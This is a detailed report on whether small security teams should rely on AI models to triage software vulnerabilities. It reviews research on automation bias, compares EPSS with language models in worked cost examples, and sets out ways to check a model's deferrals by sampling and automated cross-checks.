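The text contradicts the chart on another hard task. According to the text, aided students often assigned redundancy (spare copies of systems and data) to the wrong threats, but the chart shows all of them assigning it to ransomware, a sensible match.

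That chart does show how much a model can narrow people's answers. For two of the four defenses, every aided student chose the same threat, while the unaided students spread their choices over three or four. So if two colleagues have asked the same model, their agreement is poor evidence that they are right.

The paper also reports that students who scored higher on a psychological resilience questionnaire did better with a model. Only 10 people used one, and their questionnaire scores had a standard deviation of less than one point on a scale from 6 to 30, so the result is too weak a basis for choosing who does the triage.

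*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* (2026) simulated conditions closer to real work. Participants used an AI triage tool to investigate alerts in a mock security operations center, the team that watches an organization's networks for attacks. Small changes in how the tool phrased its explanations, and in how often it showed high-confidence alerts, pushed participants toward over-reliance or lasting skepticism. Both features are worth watching, but the abstract gives no participant numbers or effect sizes to show how much they matter.

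### What working analysts kept and changed

The best evidence from real work comes from Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*. Two researchers spent about 14 months as analysts in a large university's security operations center and built an AI "companion" there. It ran small models, mostly the 30-billion-parameter GLM-4.7-Flash, on the center's own hardware. For each security alert, it searched the center's logs and outside databases, then drafted a report with a verdict and a recommendation. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026.

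The analysts used all or part of the companion's text in 98 of the 108 closing reports, or 91 percent. They kept its verdict in only 67 percent and its recommendation in 69 percent. The paper's totals imply the following breakdown:

| Companion's verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst closed as uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 tickets) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
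| Malicious (30 tickets) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The analysts changed 36 of the companion's verdicts, many with good reason, and 34 of the changes made the verdict less alarming. Of the 26 uncertain alerts that analysts closed as benign, 15 concerned a type of network tunnel that looks suspicious in isolation. The companion had no source showing that these tunnels are ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices.

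The analysts never overturned any of the AI's 38 benign verdicts. These may all have been correct, since most security alerts are false alarms. But Banstola and colleagues did not have anyone independently recheck the tickets, so their data would not show if one of the 38 was a missed attack (an error of omission).

High reuse is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. Among the seven tickets that the companion labelled malicious and the analyst labelled benign, the researchers found one clear mistake by the companion and six judgement calls. Nobody independently checked the verdicts on which the two agreed.

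Reuse also doesn't measure trust very well, because it depended heavily on layout. The median similarity between draft and final report was 69.8 percent under the original instructions to the model, 94.2 percent under a revised version that changed only the report's layout, and 98.2 percent when analysts wrote their own instructions. These were not controlled comparisons, and only 15 tickets used the revised version. But a better layout can't have made the companion's reasoning more reliable, so analysts probably reused much of the text because it saved typing.

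Analysts also showed signs of using the companion out of habit. They sent it a follow-up message on only 17 tickets, and one of its heaviest users said near the end, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Yet the same analysts had barely used it in the first month, when it described its database searches in words. They wanted screenshots of the original pages, like those in their own reports. They used it on three tickets before the researchers added screenshots and on 105 afterwards.

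A screenshot proves that the companion did not invent a search result, but not that the search was relevant. In the one clear mistake, the alert had linked to a page about a piece of malware as background. The companion looked up that malware and reported the genuine result as though the malware were on the university's computer.

In another case, the companion invented a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. An analyst caught the error by asking where the address had come from. However, the managers had limited the companion to their more experienced analysts, who could also choose which tickets to give it. A council technician who handles security as a side job may not know what to ask.

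### Cadets and a wrong algorithm

Outside security operations, researchers can decide in advance when the advice will be wrong and count how many people follow it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) did this with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education who had done the same task in 2022.

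The easier rounds in which the AI was wrong are useful because participants could check the picture for themselves. In those rounds, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer about 8 percent of the time and members of the public about 18 percent, after adjusting for age, skill at the task and other differences. The paper also gives rates of 3.9 and 9.0 percent, which are lower because they seem to include rounds in which the AI was right.

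Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make aversion far more common than bias. That figure is doubtful because it appears to include people who already had the right answer, saw that the AI agreed and kept it. For the cadets, it rests on 516 trials, and the design would have given them AI advice in only about 524 easier rounds in total (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9).

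The cadets changed their answers more often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 percent of cases) than when they read that it was still being tested (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. The public responded about equally to tested and untested advisers.

The cadets' training may explain why they followed wrong advice less often. But they also took the survey three years later than the public and knew more about AI when they started, so the study can't isolate the effect of training.

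### Workload, time pressure and advice that is usually right

Checking advice takes time and usually finds no mistakes. If a model is right on 95 tickets out of 100 and each check takes ten minutes, a technician spends 200 minutes checking for every mistake she finds. A heavy workload leaves her less time to check, and a deadline may leave none. The more accurate the model, the longer she checks without finding a mistake. Heavy workloads, deadlines and accurate models should therefore all lead people to check less, but the evidence for these effects is uneven.

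The evidence that workload affects whether staff follow wrong AI advice is indirect. The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed annotations suggested by an AI. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had favorable attitudes to AI. The effort of making one correction is different from the pressure of a long queue, but the result implies that people will overrule a triage tool less often if they have to fill in a form to do it. Van Gerwen and colleagues cite reviews that found workload and mental strain affect how much people rely on automated advice, but their own experiment did not vary either factor.

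There is even less direct evidence on the effect of time pressure. Kahn and colleagues gave participants either ten or seven seconds per aircraft, but they also changed how much of the aircraft was visible and measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, so their results can't show the effect of the shorter time. The abstract of *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* describes time pressure as part of work in real operations centers but reports no test of its effect.

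The effect of usually-correct advice is better established. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people consistently made more automation-bias errors with a highly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A highly accurate aid makes fewer mistakes, but people catch a smaller share of them, so the total number of mistakes does not necessarily rise.

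Medical experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) show that people given wrong AI advice can start making more mistakes within minutes. Students classified images of tissue as healthy or diseased according to which of two colors covered more of the image. A simulated AI gave the right answer for 50 of the 60 images and the wrong answer for all ten images of one type. Students who had no information about the AI's accuracy made more mistakes on the second five of those ten images than on the first five.

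These students noticed that the AI made mistakes. Afterwards, they estimated its error rate at 22 percent on average, slightly above the true rate of 17 percent. But knowing the overall error rate is not enough to identify which recommendations are wrong.

### What a warning achieves

Vicente and Matute ran these experiments to test whether a warning helps. In the first, with 175 students, some read that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80 percent were correct, and some read neither. In the second, 198 people recruited online read either a general warning that AI systems are fallible and can be biased, or no warning. The table gives the share of mistakes on the type of image the AI always got wrong, both with the AI and in a later phase without it.

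| What participants read | Mistakes with the AI | Mistakes after the AI was removed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | about 17% | about 14% |

The general warning was only a few sentences long, but it nearly halved mistakes. In the first experiment, it also did no harm on the images where the AI was right. This is reassuring for anyone worried that warnings make people reject good advice, but the task was so easy that participants hardly needed the AI's help. In vulnerability triage, a technician who grows suspicious of the model may have nothing better to rely on.

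The results are less clear on how to word a warning. Vicente and Matute recommend that warnings emphasize the risk of error rather than the rate of accuracy, but the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was not statistically significant.

The third experiment, with 243 people, added a group that worked without any AI. People who had both the AI and the warning still made more mistakes than that group, so the warning removed only part of the harm.

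A team shouldn't assume that its staff will question a wrong "this can wait" more closely than a wrong "this is urgent." The medical equivalents are a missed disease and a false alarm. In the second experiment, participants without a warning followed wrong advice more often when it was a false alarm (35 percent) than when it missed a disease (24 percent), but the type of error had no significant effect in the overall analysis or in the third experiment.

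The mistakes also persisted after the researchers removed the AI and participants had only the image and the rule. If the same happens in security work, a technician who spends months with a model that overrates severity could start to overrate it herself, which would make her worse at catching the model's errors.

All these participants read the warning once and finished soon afterwards. A banner that staff see above every ticket for a year may well lose its effect, but experiments this short can't test that.

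### Whether being held accountable helps

The classic test of accountability is *Accountability and automation bias* by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000). Participants performed a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes missed events or gave wrong instructions. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as response time, did not have the same benefit.

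This distinction matters for an office that measures its technicians by how many tickets they close. They would be accountable, but for speed.

Two years earlier, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had published a study of professional pilots in which telling the pilots they would be held accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and make fewer errors. Those pilots may simply have been more careful, so the result doesn't show that a manager can create the same attitude with a policy.

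The question remains unsettled. Van Gerwen and colleagues (2026) cite research on both sides and note that students in an experiment do not face the accountability that professionals do.

The university fieldwork is consistent with the idea that accountability encourages care, but did not test it. The analysts signed the closing reports themselves and used the companion at their own risk, because the center had not officially approved it. Banstola and colleagues expected some caution under those conditions and wonder what would happen if managers formally endorsed the companion. Endorsement could make analysts feel less responsible for their mistakes.

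### Whether explanations change decisions

Many triage tools explain each priority they assign, on the assumption that staff can use the explanations to spot mistakes. None of the studies that Ullah and colleagues reviewed tested this with human analysts, and wider research gives little reason to expect it to work. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together.

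The closest security evidence concerns warnings from tools that scan source code for flaws. Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*, first asked 20 students and professionals to judge whether such warnings were real. The participants saw some warnings with explanations from GPT-4 and others in a conventional tool. They found GPT-4's explanations clearer, and 13 of the 20 preferred them, but they were not significantly more accurate when using them. Depending on the tool and the order, they were right between 24 and 56 percent of the time. The explanations could also mislead, because their fixed format sometimes led GPT-4 to explain a false alarm as a real flaw.

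Johnson and colleagues then built a version that had to read the project's code and the scanner's rule before it explained anything. In an experiment with 24 people, the odds of proposing a correct repair were 2.6 times as high with the new version as with the old one. There was no detectable difference in how accurately participants judged whether a warning was real, but the researchers say the experiment can't establish that the two versions were equally good. Participants did not trust the new explanations more than the old ones, although they could check only the new ones.

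In interviews, participants said they based their trust on their own reading of the code and valued the explanation because it helped them find the relevant code quickly. A council technician usually has no code to read, so the closest equivalent would be an explanation that points to the sentence in the supplier's advisory, or the line in the council's inventory, that the priority depends on.

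## When is a small team better off relying on AI triage?

EPSS, a free statistical score, has so far worked much better than language models for deciding which flaws to fix first. In a test on 50,000 CVEs, a team that could fix a tenth of them would have caught about 80 percent of the exploited flaws by following EPSS and 20 to 35 percent by following a language model. The language models tested are old, and the people who ran the test have a commercial interest in the result. A small team is more likely to gain from a language model on work that EPSS can't do, such as finding out which of its own machines and services a flaw affects.

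### What the team would do without a model

Many teams fix vulnerabilities in order of CVSS score. Empirical Security, a company whose staff helped create EPSS, found that fixing everything scored 7 or above would cover 74.6 percent of the flaws that attackers exploited in the following month, but only about 6 percent of the fixes would be for exploited flaws. The policy can also mean acting on more than half of all published CVEs, according to the company's press release, *Latest version of the industry’s leading exploitation prediction model*.

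A team of two has to stop far sooner, and CVSS scores hardly distinguish between flaws near the top of the list. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) ranked 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025 and kept the top 5 percent, or 1,919. Flaws scored 9.8 filled 1,678 of those places, but more than twice that many flaws had that score, so the researchers took the oldest first. A county working from a spreadsheet might choose among them alphabetically without realizing it.

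A second option is to fix whatever is in KEV and then follow EPSS. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) combines these two with CVSS in a fixed sequence. EPSS is itself a machine-learning system that uses about 1,400 signals, updated daily, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. A technician can look up a score with one line of code and no account.

The team could also buy a managed service. Wyoming's security chief, who uses a bought-in AI platform and called it a decision aid, told StateTech about an incident that spread from one machine to more than 300 within minutes. He credited AI with showing analysts the extent of the incident in time. His account is a good reason to buy help with detecting attacks, but it doesn't show how well a supplier would rank patches. A supplier might resell EPSS or a language model's opinion, so a council should ask what share of exploited flaws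 the supplier's rankings have caught.

Finally, the team could leave the queue unread and rely on automatic updates. This is probably common, and AI triage looks best when compared with it.

### Room for 1,000 fixes

Two measures describe how well a team chooses which vulnerabilities to fix when it can fix only a limited number. Coverage is the share of all exploited vulnerabilities that the team fixed. Efficiency is the share of the team's fixes that were for exploited vulnerabilities.

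Empirical Security's *Benchmarking LLMs on the Vulnerability Prioritization Task* used these measures to compare three language models with EPSS. A program put each CVE's public record into a prompt and asked each model for the probability that attackers would exploit the flaw within 30 days. For a team able to fix 10 percent of the CVEs, coverage was about 20 percent with GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7, about 35 percent with Gemini 2.5 and about 80 percent with EPSS.

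Suppose a team faces 10,000 CVEs, attackers exploit 200 of them, and the team has time for 1,000 fixes. Those coverage rates would give the following results:

| How the team chooses | Exploited flaws fixed | Exploited flaws left open | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 | 180 | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini or Claude 3.7 | 40 | 160 | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 70 | 130 | 7% |
| EPSS | 160 | 40 | 16% |

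Even with EPSS, 840 of the 1,000 fixes are for flaws that nobody exploited. No method could exceed 20 percent efficiency here, because only 200 flaws were exploited.

The models' probabilities were too high on the whole, though they also underestimated many flaws. The models gave many flaws the same few probabilities, so a team that tried to cut the list at exactly 1,000 would face the same ties as with CVSS. Efficiency fell sharply once coverage passed about 15 percent. Empirical Security attributes this to the models running out of flaws with published reports of exploitation. If so, the models were mostly recognizing attacks that somebody had already reported, and a team can look many of those up in KEV.

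Empirical Security sells a rival model and reports that this model reached 95 percent coverage in the same test. The company released its program and the models' scores, so others can check the work. But the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with a current model.

The company's argument about price is weak for a small team. Scoring the 50,000 CVEs with all three models cost $2,400, so the company calculates that scoring 250,000 CVEs every hour would cost $288,000 a day. A council has no reason to score that many CVEs that often. At the same rate, scoring 500 flaws with one model would cost about $8 a day if done once daily.

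### Flaws that attackers have not used yet

Martinuz and Ceravolo found much lower coverage for EPSS in an independent test. They looked only at newly published flaws, removed any that CISA had already listed in KEV, and ranked the rest by their scores 30 days after publication. They then counted how many of the flaws added to KEV over the next 180 days had ranked in the top 10 percent.

| Flaws published | Later entered KEV | Caught by EPSS | Caught by CVSS |
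|---|---|---|---|
| March 17 to December 31, 2025 | 40 | 20 | 9 |
| January 1 to March 31, 2026 | 11 | 3 | 5 |

EPSS clearly did better than CVSS on the 2025 flaws. The 2026 result is based on 11 flaws, and CVSS could have caught one to five of them, depending on how the researchers broke ties.

The two tests measure different things. Empirical Security's test covered CVEs of all ages, many of which attackers had presumably been using for years, and it seems to have counted exploitation much more broadly than CISA does. *Introducing EPSS v4* refers to evidence of around 12,000 vulnerabilities exploited every month, whereas CISA adds about 19 a month to KEV. A team can therefore expect EPSS to find most flaws with a history of attacks but to miss at least half of the new ones that CISA will later list.

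That doesn't mean the language models do better on new flaws. Nobody has tested them on Martinuz and Ceravolo's data, and if they depend on published reports of exploitation, their coverage of new flaws should fall too.

EPSS scores can also rise quickly. CVE-2025-68613 had a score of 0.035 a week after publication and 0.638 at 30 days, and CISA listed it about seven weeks after that. Even the first score put it in the top 5 percent, so a team should go by a flaw's rank and not its probability alone. Both of Martinuz and Ceravolo's groups predate EPSS version 5, which came out on June 15, 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a 23 percent improvement over the previous model, but that figure comes from the developers.

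Better forecasts than EPSS are possible, though a language model may not be the best way to get them. *ThreatLens* (Motamedi Sedeh, Shahrivar and colleagues, 2026) ranked flaws each week using only evidence available at the time, including security advisories, published attack code, CVSS and EPSS itself. Of the flaws that would enter KEV within 30 days, EPSS alone placed 24.7 percent in the weekly top 20. A small language model trained on the written evidence placed 75.6 percent there. Logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, placed 80.0 percent using a table of numbers such as advisory counts and the age of published attack code.

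Two of the flaws the simpler method caught were in products a council might well own. The method ranked a DigiEver video recorder flaw in the top 10 six weeks before CISA listed it, when EPSS ranked it 152nd. It also ranked a Microsoft SharePoint flaw ninth 30 days before CISA listed it, when EPSS ranked it 166th.

These success rates would be lower in real use. For every flaw that was about to enter KEV, the researchers included only 50 others, so a typical weekly list had about 510 candidates. A real list would have many thousands for the same 20 places. The comparison between methods is more informative than the percentages, and it suggests that the choice of evidence matters more than how sophisticated the model is.

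Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Compute-Budgeted Exploitability Evidence Graphs for Prospective Vulnerability Triage*, found a related problem with searching for evidence. When they added a model to select the documents most relevant to each CVE, their system caught fewer of the flaws that attackers later exploited. These documents tended to repeat the CVE description, which doesn't show whether anyone is using the flaw. A chatbot with web search could easily have the same problem.

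Their paper also gives a reason to distrust suppliers' impressive success rates. A test that included documents from after the decision date, and mixed old and new flaws at random, made the system look 8.5 times as good at catching future exploitation. A supplier who quotes a success rate should be able to say what information its system had on the day it made each prediction.

*Polar* (Tang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but used EPSS scores as the correct answers for the likelihood of exploitation. A model could do well only by agreeing with EPSS, so the main results can't show that any model forecasts better than EPSS. In a side experiment with incomplete records, a language model working alone scored 60.3 out of 100 for putting the most urgent flaws at the top, compared with 53.8 for a ranking modeled on EPSS and 71.2 for the paper's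 full system. The models may have remembered some of these flaws from training, but a flaw without a CVE number has no EPSS score, so a team has to judge it some other way.

Ullah and colleagues reviewed 23 studies and found language models "competitive but not decisive" against EPSS at predicting exploitation. The models did better than older machine-learning methods when the evidence was mostly text, and about equally well when it was already in a table.

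### What EPSS leaves out

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that EPSS is a worldwide estimate and leaves out an organization's own protections and the damage an attack would do. A team has to account for both itself.

Suppose a flaw in the screen that shows a swimming pool's opening times has an EPSS score of 0.30, and a flaw in the payroll server has a score of 0.02. Replacing the screen would cost $2,000, while losing the payroll server would cost $500,000. Multiplying score by cost gives 600 for the screen and 10,000 for payroll, so payroll comes first. But if a firewall makes attackers only a twentieth as likely to reach the payroll server, its figure falls to 500 and the screen comes first. These figures are useful only for ordering the two repairs, because neither score is the chance of an attack on this council.

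A spreadsheet is enough for the arithmetic. Gathering the facts is harder, because they may be spread over a scanner report, an old inventory, a contract and somebody's email. Using a language model to connect these records is more promising than using it to forecast attacks.

*Design and Evaluation of a Context-Aware Orchestration Framework for Vulnerability Prioritization* (Meulien, 2026) compared two ways for an AI model to answer questions from the records of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. The questions concerned which servers a flaw affected, who owned them and what to do about them. When fixed programs fetched and joined the records before the model wrote the answer, the system scored 98.4 percent. When the model decided what to look up, it scored 90.0 percent.

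That difference is weaker evidence than it appears. The test had only 14 questions, and both designs answered all of them correctly until Meulien injected artificial faults, such as skipped lookups and dropped records. Each design had its own fault rates, so the gap partly reflects assumptions about how often each would fail. The perfect scores are encouraging, but they come from a bank with orderly records.

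The team should decide for itself how important each service is. Models barely distinguished a leisure center from a national power company in the SSVC tests, and a council has few enough services that someone could rank them in an afternoon.

### An expected-cost rule

A team can compare its options by adding up what each would cost:

Expected cost = (D × q × L) + (W × c) + (H × w)

- D is the number of exploited flaws left open, q the chance that one of them leads to a break-in here, and L the cost of a break-in.
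- W is the number of fixes spent on flaws nobody exploited, and c the cost of one fix.
- H is the number of hours spent checking the triage, and w the cost of an hour.

For the team with 10,000 CVEs, suppose each exploited flaw left open has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a $500,000 break-in. A fix takes two hours at $50 an hour. Checking a model's advice takes five minutes per flaw, or 83 hours for the 1,000 flaws it selects. These inputs are invented, and a team should replace them with its own.

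| Choice | Expected break-ins | Wasted fixes | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the queue unread | $500,000 | $0 | $0 | $500,000 |
| GPT-4o mini or Claude 3.7 | $400,000 | $96,000 | $4,000 | $500,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 | $325,000 | $93,000 | $4,000 | $422,000 |
| EPSS | $100,000 | $84,000 | $0 | $184,000 |

EPSS costs less than the language models in every column, so changing the price of a break-in, a fix or an hour can't make a language model the cheaper choice. A model could beat EPSS only by catching more of the exploited flaws. If it needed this much checking, it would have to catch at least 162 of the 200, compared with EPSS's 160.

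The choice between using a weak model and leaving the queue unread is much closer. With these inputs, the two weaker models save nothing, because the cost of wasted fixes and checking cancels out the savings from the break-ins they prevent. If a break-in is half as likely, all three models cost more than doing nothing, and EPSS is still the cheapest option. If one update fixes many flaws, so that a wasted fix costs $20 instead of $100, even the weaker models are worth using.

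EPSS's lead depends on its coverage. With the 27 percent coverage that Martinuz and Ceravolo found for early 2026, EPSS's total would be roughly $460,000, not much better than leaving the queue unread.

A model that supplements EPSS meets the rule more easily. Each additional exploited flaw that the team catches is worth $2,600 here, so a net gain of two would cover the cost of all 83 hours of checking. If the model's advice adds four exploited flaws but displaces five that EPSS had selected, the team has spent money on a worse list. A team with no spare time should also value those 83 hours at more than their cost in wages, since it would otherwise spend them on about 40 repairs.

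The same calculation gives a ceiling for a supplier's fee. If Empirical Security's commercial model really reached 95 percent coverage, it would save this team $78,000 compared with EPSS. A council should want independent evidence before paying close to that much.

### The arguments for and against reliance

Christian Napier, Utah's director of AI, wants security staff to be among the heaviest users of AI. In *Cyber in the AI Era* (Kinkade and Knell, 2026), he describes tools that examine "a trillion parameters of traffic" a day and says, "There's no way a human being can do this." The people responsible for public systems do seem to be falling behind. Jenkins (2026) reports that only 22 percent of state security chiefs felt confident they could protect public data, down from 48 percent in 2022.

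Opponents can accept all of this and still reject language models for ranking flaws. Napier's figure concerns network traffic. The list of new CVEs is far too long for two people to read, but an ordinary computer can sort it in seconds, and EPSS already scores it every day. His argument shows that the sorting must be automated, but EPSS can do that without a language model.

Supporters of AI triage point out that a sorted list still leaves the technician with 1,000 identifiers and a number beside each. She has to find out what each flaw is, whether the council has the affected feature switched on, and whom to call about it. EPSS does none of this work, and a model can do at least some of it. That is a strong reason to use a model after the ranking, but no reason to let it do the ranking.

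The main argument against relying on AI triage is that a team would accept errors it can't see in exchange for something it could get for free. A wrongly deferred flaw may never produce a ticket, so a model could miss most of the exploited flaws for a year and still appear to work well. The team might learn of a miss only after a break-in, and only if it traced the break-in to that flaw.

EPSS also misses exploited flaws, and a technician who follows it gets no more warning of a miss than one who follows a chatbot. In the worked example, following EPSS leaves 40 exploited flaws open. In each of Martinuz and Ceravolo's groups, more than half of the flaws that later entered KEV were in neither the EPSS nor the CVSS top 5 percent.

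But outsiders can count EPSS's misses because its daily scores are public and archived. Two researchers in Milan used the archive to reconstruct its predictions for more than 50,000 flaws and published the results. A council that uses a private prompt has no such record unless it keeps one, and a supplier can change the model behind the prompt at any time. Until someone publishes a similar test of a current model, a team that ranks its flaws with one is relying on predictions of unknown accuracy.

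## How can two or three people check the AI's judgements?

Three people can check a triage model in about 13 hours a week if a program makes the routine comparisons and they concentrate on the deferred flaws that could do the most damage. Reading a random sample will show whether the model often defers flaws wrongly, but it would probably miss a single disastrous deferral among a thousand. Nobody appears to have tested a full set of such checks in a small public body, so the case for them rests mostly on arithmetic and studies of related tasks.

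Larger teams often check everything. One participant in the practitioner study *Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said, "Every output is reviewed by my team before it is acted on." A council with two or three security staff has to be more selective. Suppose its scanner produces 400 new findings a week, of which the model defers 350. Reading all 400 at six minutes each would take one person 40 hours.

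### Checks a program can run on every ticket

The easiest check is to compare every deferred ticket with the KEV catalog each morning and reopen any match. This catches flaws the model wrongly deferred and flaws that were safe to defer until attackers started using them. A technician could write a script to do this in a day, and reading the matches takes minutes because the catalog grows slowly.

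The script can't reopen a ticket for a flaw that the scanner never matched to the council's software, so someone should also read each new KEV entry and check whether the council owns the product. This takes about an hour a month.

KEV lists a flaw only after attackers have used it, so the program should also sort the deferred tickets by EPSS score. Reading the ten highest-scoring tickets takes an hour a week. This check will catch some dangerous deferrals early, but in Martinuz and Ceravolo's tests, at least half of the new flaws that later entered KEV ranked outside the top tenth by EPSS score.

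Suppliers' advisories take more effort because they have no common format. The team could subscribe to notices from its ten or so most important suppliers and compare them with its tickets, perhaps for half an hour a week. An advisory can include details that the CVE record omits, such as whether an attacker needs an account. Legacy systems whose suppliers have closed will have no advisories.

The program should also use fixed rules to compute scores and deadlines from the model's answers, as Feng and colleagues recommend for CVSS. This prevents arithmetic mistakes, but the model's answers can still be wrong. For BOD 26-04, a technician can enter the sixteen combinations and check the results against CERT/CC's table in under an hour.

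For some flaws, CISA has published its own answers on automation and control. The council can also have the model answer the same questions about those flaws without seeing CISA's answers, and keep a running count of how often the two disagree. This takes almost no staff time. The model may do worse on the flaws CISA hasn't covered, since those records may contain less detail.

### Quotations, repeat runs and confidence scores

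A program can reject any answer that doesn't quote one of the documents in the prompt. Matching the quoted words takes no staff time and would have caught the web address that the AI companion invented in the university study. It would have missed the same tool's mistake about malware, because the tool relied on a real but irrelevant page. Feng and colleagues list automatically checking a model's reasons against the sentences behind them as an open problem, so a person still has to judge whether a quotation supports the answer.

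Requiring proof can also lead the AI to set a priority too low. In Feng and colleagues' trial with rewritten reports, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a file-overwriting flaw only 4.0 because the reporter's demonstration had created a file without overwriting one. The wording of the rewritten reports also affected scores. When an early version added that the reporter had not claimed an account takeover, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the email-address flaw only 2.4, well below the government's 3.5.

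When the program rejects an answer, it should record "unknown" instead of "no", and the rule should treat that as the dangerous answer until someone has checked. Feng and colleagues would also have a person review any high or critical rating that depends on a chain of attacks, on damage spreading to other components or on missing facts. This mainly prevents wasted repairs. To prevent missed attacks, the program should require the AI to quote evidence for any claim that makes it safe to wait, such as an inventory entry showing that the vulnerable feature is switched off on that server.

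Running every ticket twice reveals answers that change by chance. At the prices in Empirical Security's test, repeating 400 tickets would cost about $6. The second run should also group each ticket with different reports in the prompt, since the other reports can affect the result. If the two runs disagree on 5 percent of the 400 tickets, reading those 20 takes two hours. Agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right, because a model can repeat its mistakes and different models tend to make the same ones. A second opinion based on different evidence, such as EPSS, is more useful.

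Some tools also give a probability that an item is dangerous, and a team may want a cut-off above which it always acts. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, derive one from the costs of the two errors. Let p be the probability that the item is dangerous, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Deferring the item has an expected cost of p × M, and escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Escalating is therefore the cheaper choice when:

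p ≥ F / (F + M)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off for escalation is 1/11, or about 9 percent. Chowdhury and Tanvir add a safety rule that escalates any item about which the model is highly uncertain, defined as a probability between 45 and 55 percent. With a 9 percent cut-off, this rule changes nothing, because the team would already escalate those items. To have any effect, it would need to cover probabilities just below the cut-off, such as 5 to 9 percent.

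The method's test used recorded network traffic, with fixed rules standing in for analysts. The formula also needs probabilities that match how often attacks happen. The language models in Empirical Security's test did not produce such probabilities, so a council shouldn't defer fixing a flaw because a chatbot gave it a low probability of attack.

### How many deferred tickets to read

To find out how often the model wrongly defers flaws, someone has to read deferred tickets chosen at random. Suppose a share r of the pile is wrongly deferred. The chance that one random ticket is sound is 1 − r, and in a large pile the chance that n random tickets are all sound is (1 − r)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mistake, the team needs (1 − r)ⁿ to be no more than 0.05, which gives:

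n = ln 0.05 / ln (1 − r)

For a 2 percent rate, ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 is 148.3, so the team must read 149 tickets. The table gives results for other rates, with hours based on six minutes per ticket.

| Share wrongly deferred | Tickets to read | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3 |
| 5% | 59 | 6 |
| 2% | 149 | 15 |
| 1% | 299 | 30 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 300 |

A team would spot a bad tool quickly. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrongly deferred about 12 percent of outcomes in Al Haddad and colleagues' test, and at that rate checking 23 tickets would be enough.

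If the reader finds no mistakes among 149 tickets, the team can be 95 percent confident that the mistake rate is below about 2 percent, which could still mean almost 20 wrongly deferred flaws in a pile of 1,000. This assumes that the reader recognizes every mistake. If she notices only seven in ten, she has to read 213 tickets for the same confidence, which takes 21 hours.

A team of three can spread the checking over several weeks. Reading 30 tickets a week takes three hours. If the team finds no AI mistakes in the first week, it can rule out only error rates above about 10 percent. After five such weeks, it has read 150 tickets and can rule out error rates above about 2 percent. The team can combine the weeks only if the model, the prompt and the mix of flaws stay much the same, so it should restart the count when the supplier changes the model.

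Sampling is a poor way to find rare mistakes. If one of 1,000 deferred tickets would lead to a disaster, a sample of 149 has only a 15 percent chance of including it. The problem is worse for security alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a large operation where only about 0.01 percent of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. A random sample would need about 30,000 alerts to have a 95 percent chance of including one linked to a real attack.

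The team should therefore choose some tickets by how much damage a mistake could do. It can list its critical machines, such as domain controllers, backup servers, payroll and anything the public can reach, and read every deferred ticket about them. If there are 20 a week, this takes two hours. This check works however rare mistakes are, but it can't catch a mistake on a machine that nobody thought to list.

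The reviewer needs to check the facts about the affected machine as well as the flaw. Ullah and colleagues warn that scoring a CVE in general is a different task from ranking it for a particular asset.

### Hidden answers and known cases

People who see a wrong recommendation sometimes follow it, so the program should hide the model's priority until the reader has entered her own. Doing this for the random sample adds almost no time. The program should also keep her first answer, in case she changes it after seeing the model's. Hiding the priority won't help if the CVE record is wrong or misleading, because it will probably mislead both the reader and the model.

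A disagreement between a team member and the model doesn't prove that the model is wrong, since people's own ratings are inconsistent. The third team member can choose between the two priorities, preferably without knowing which one came from the model.

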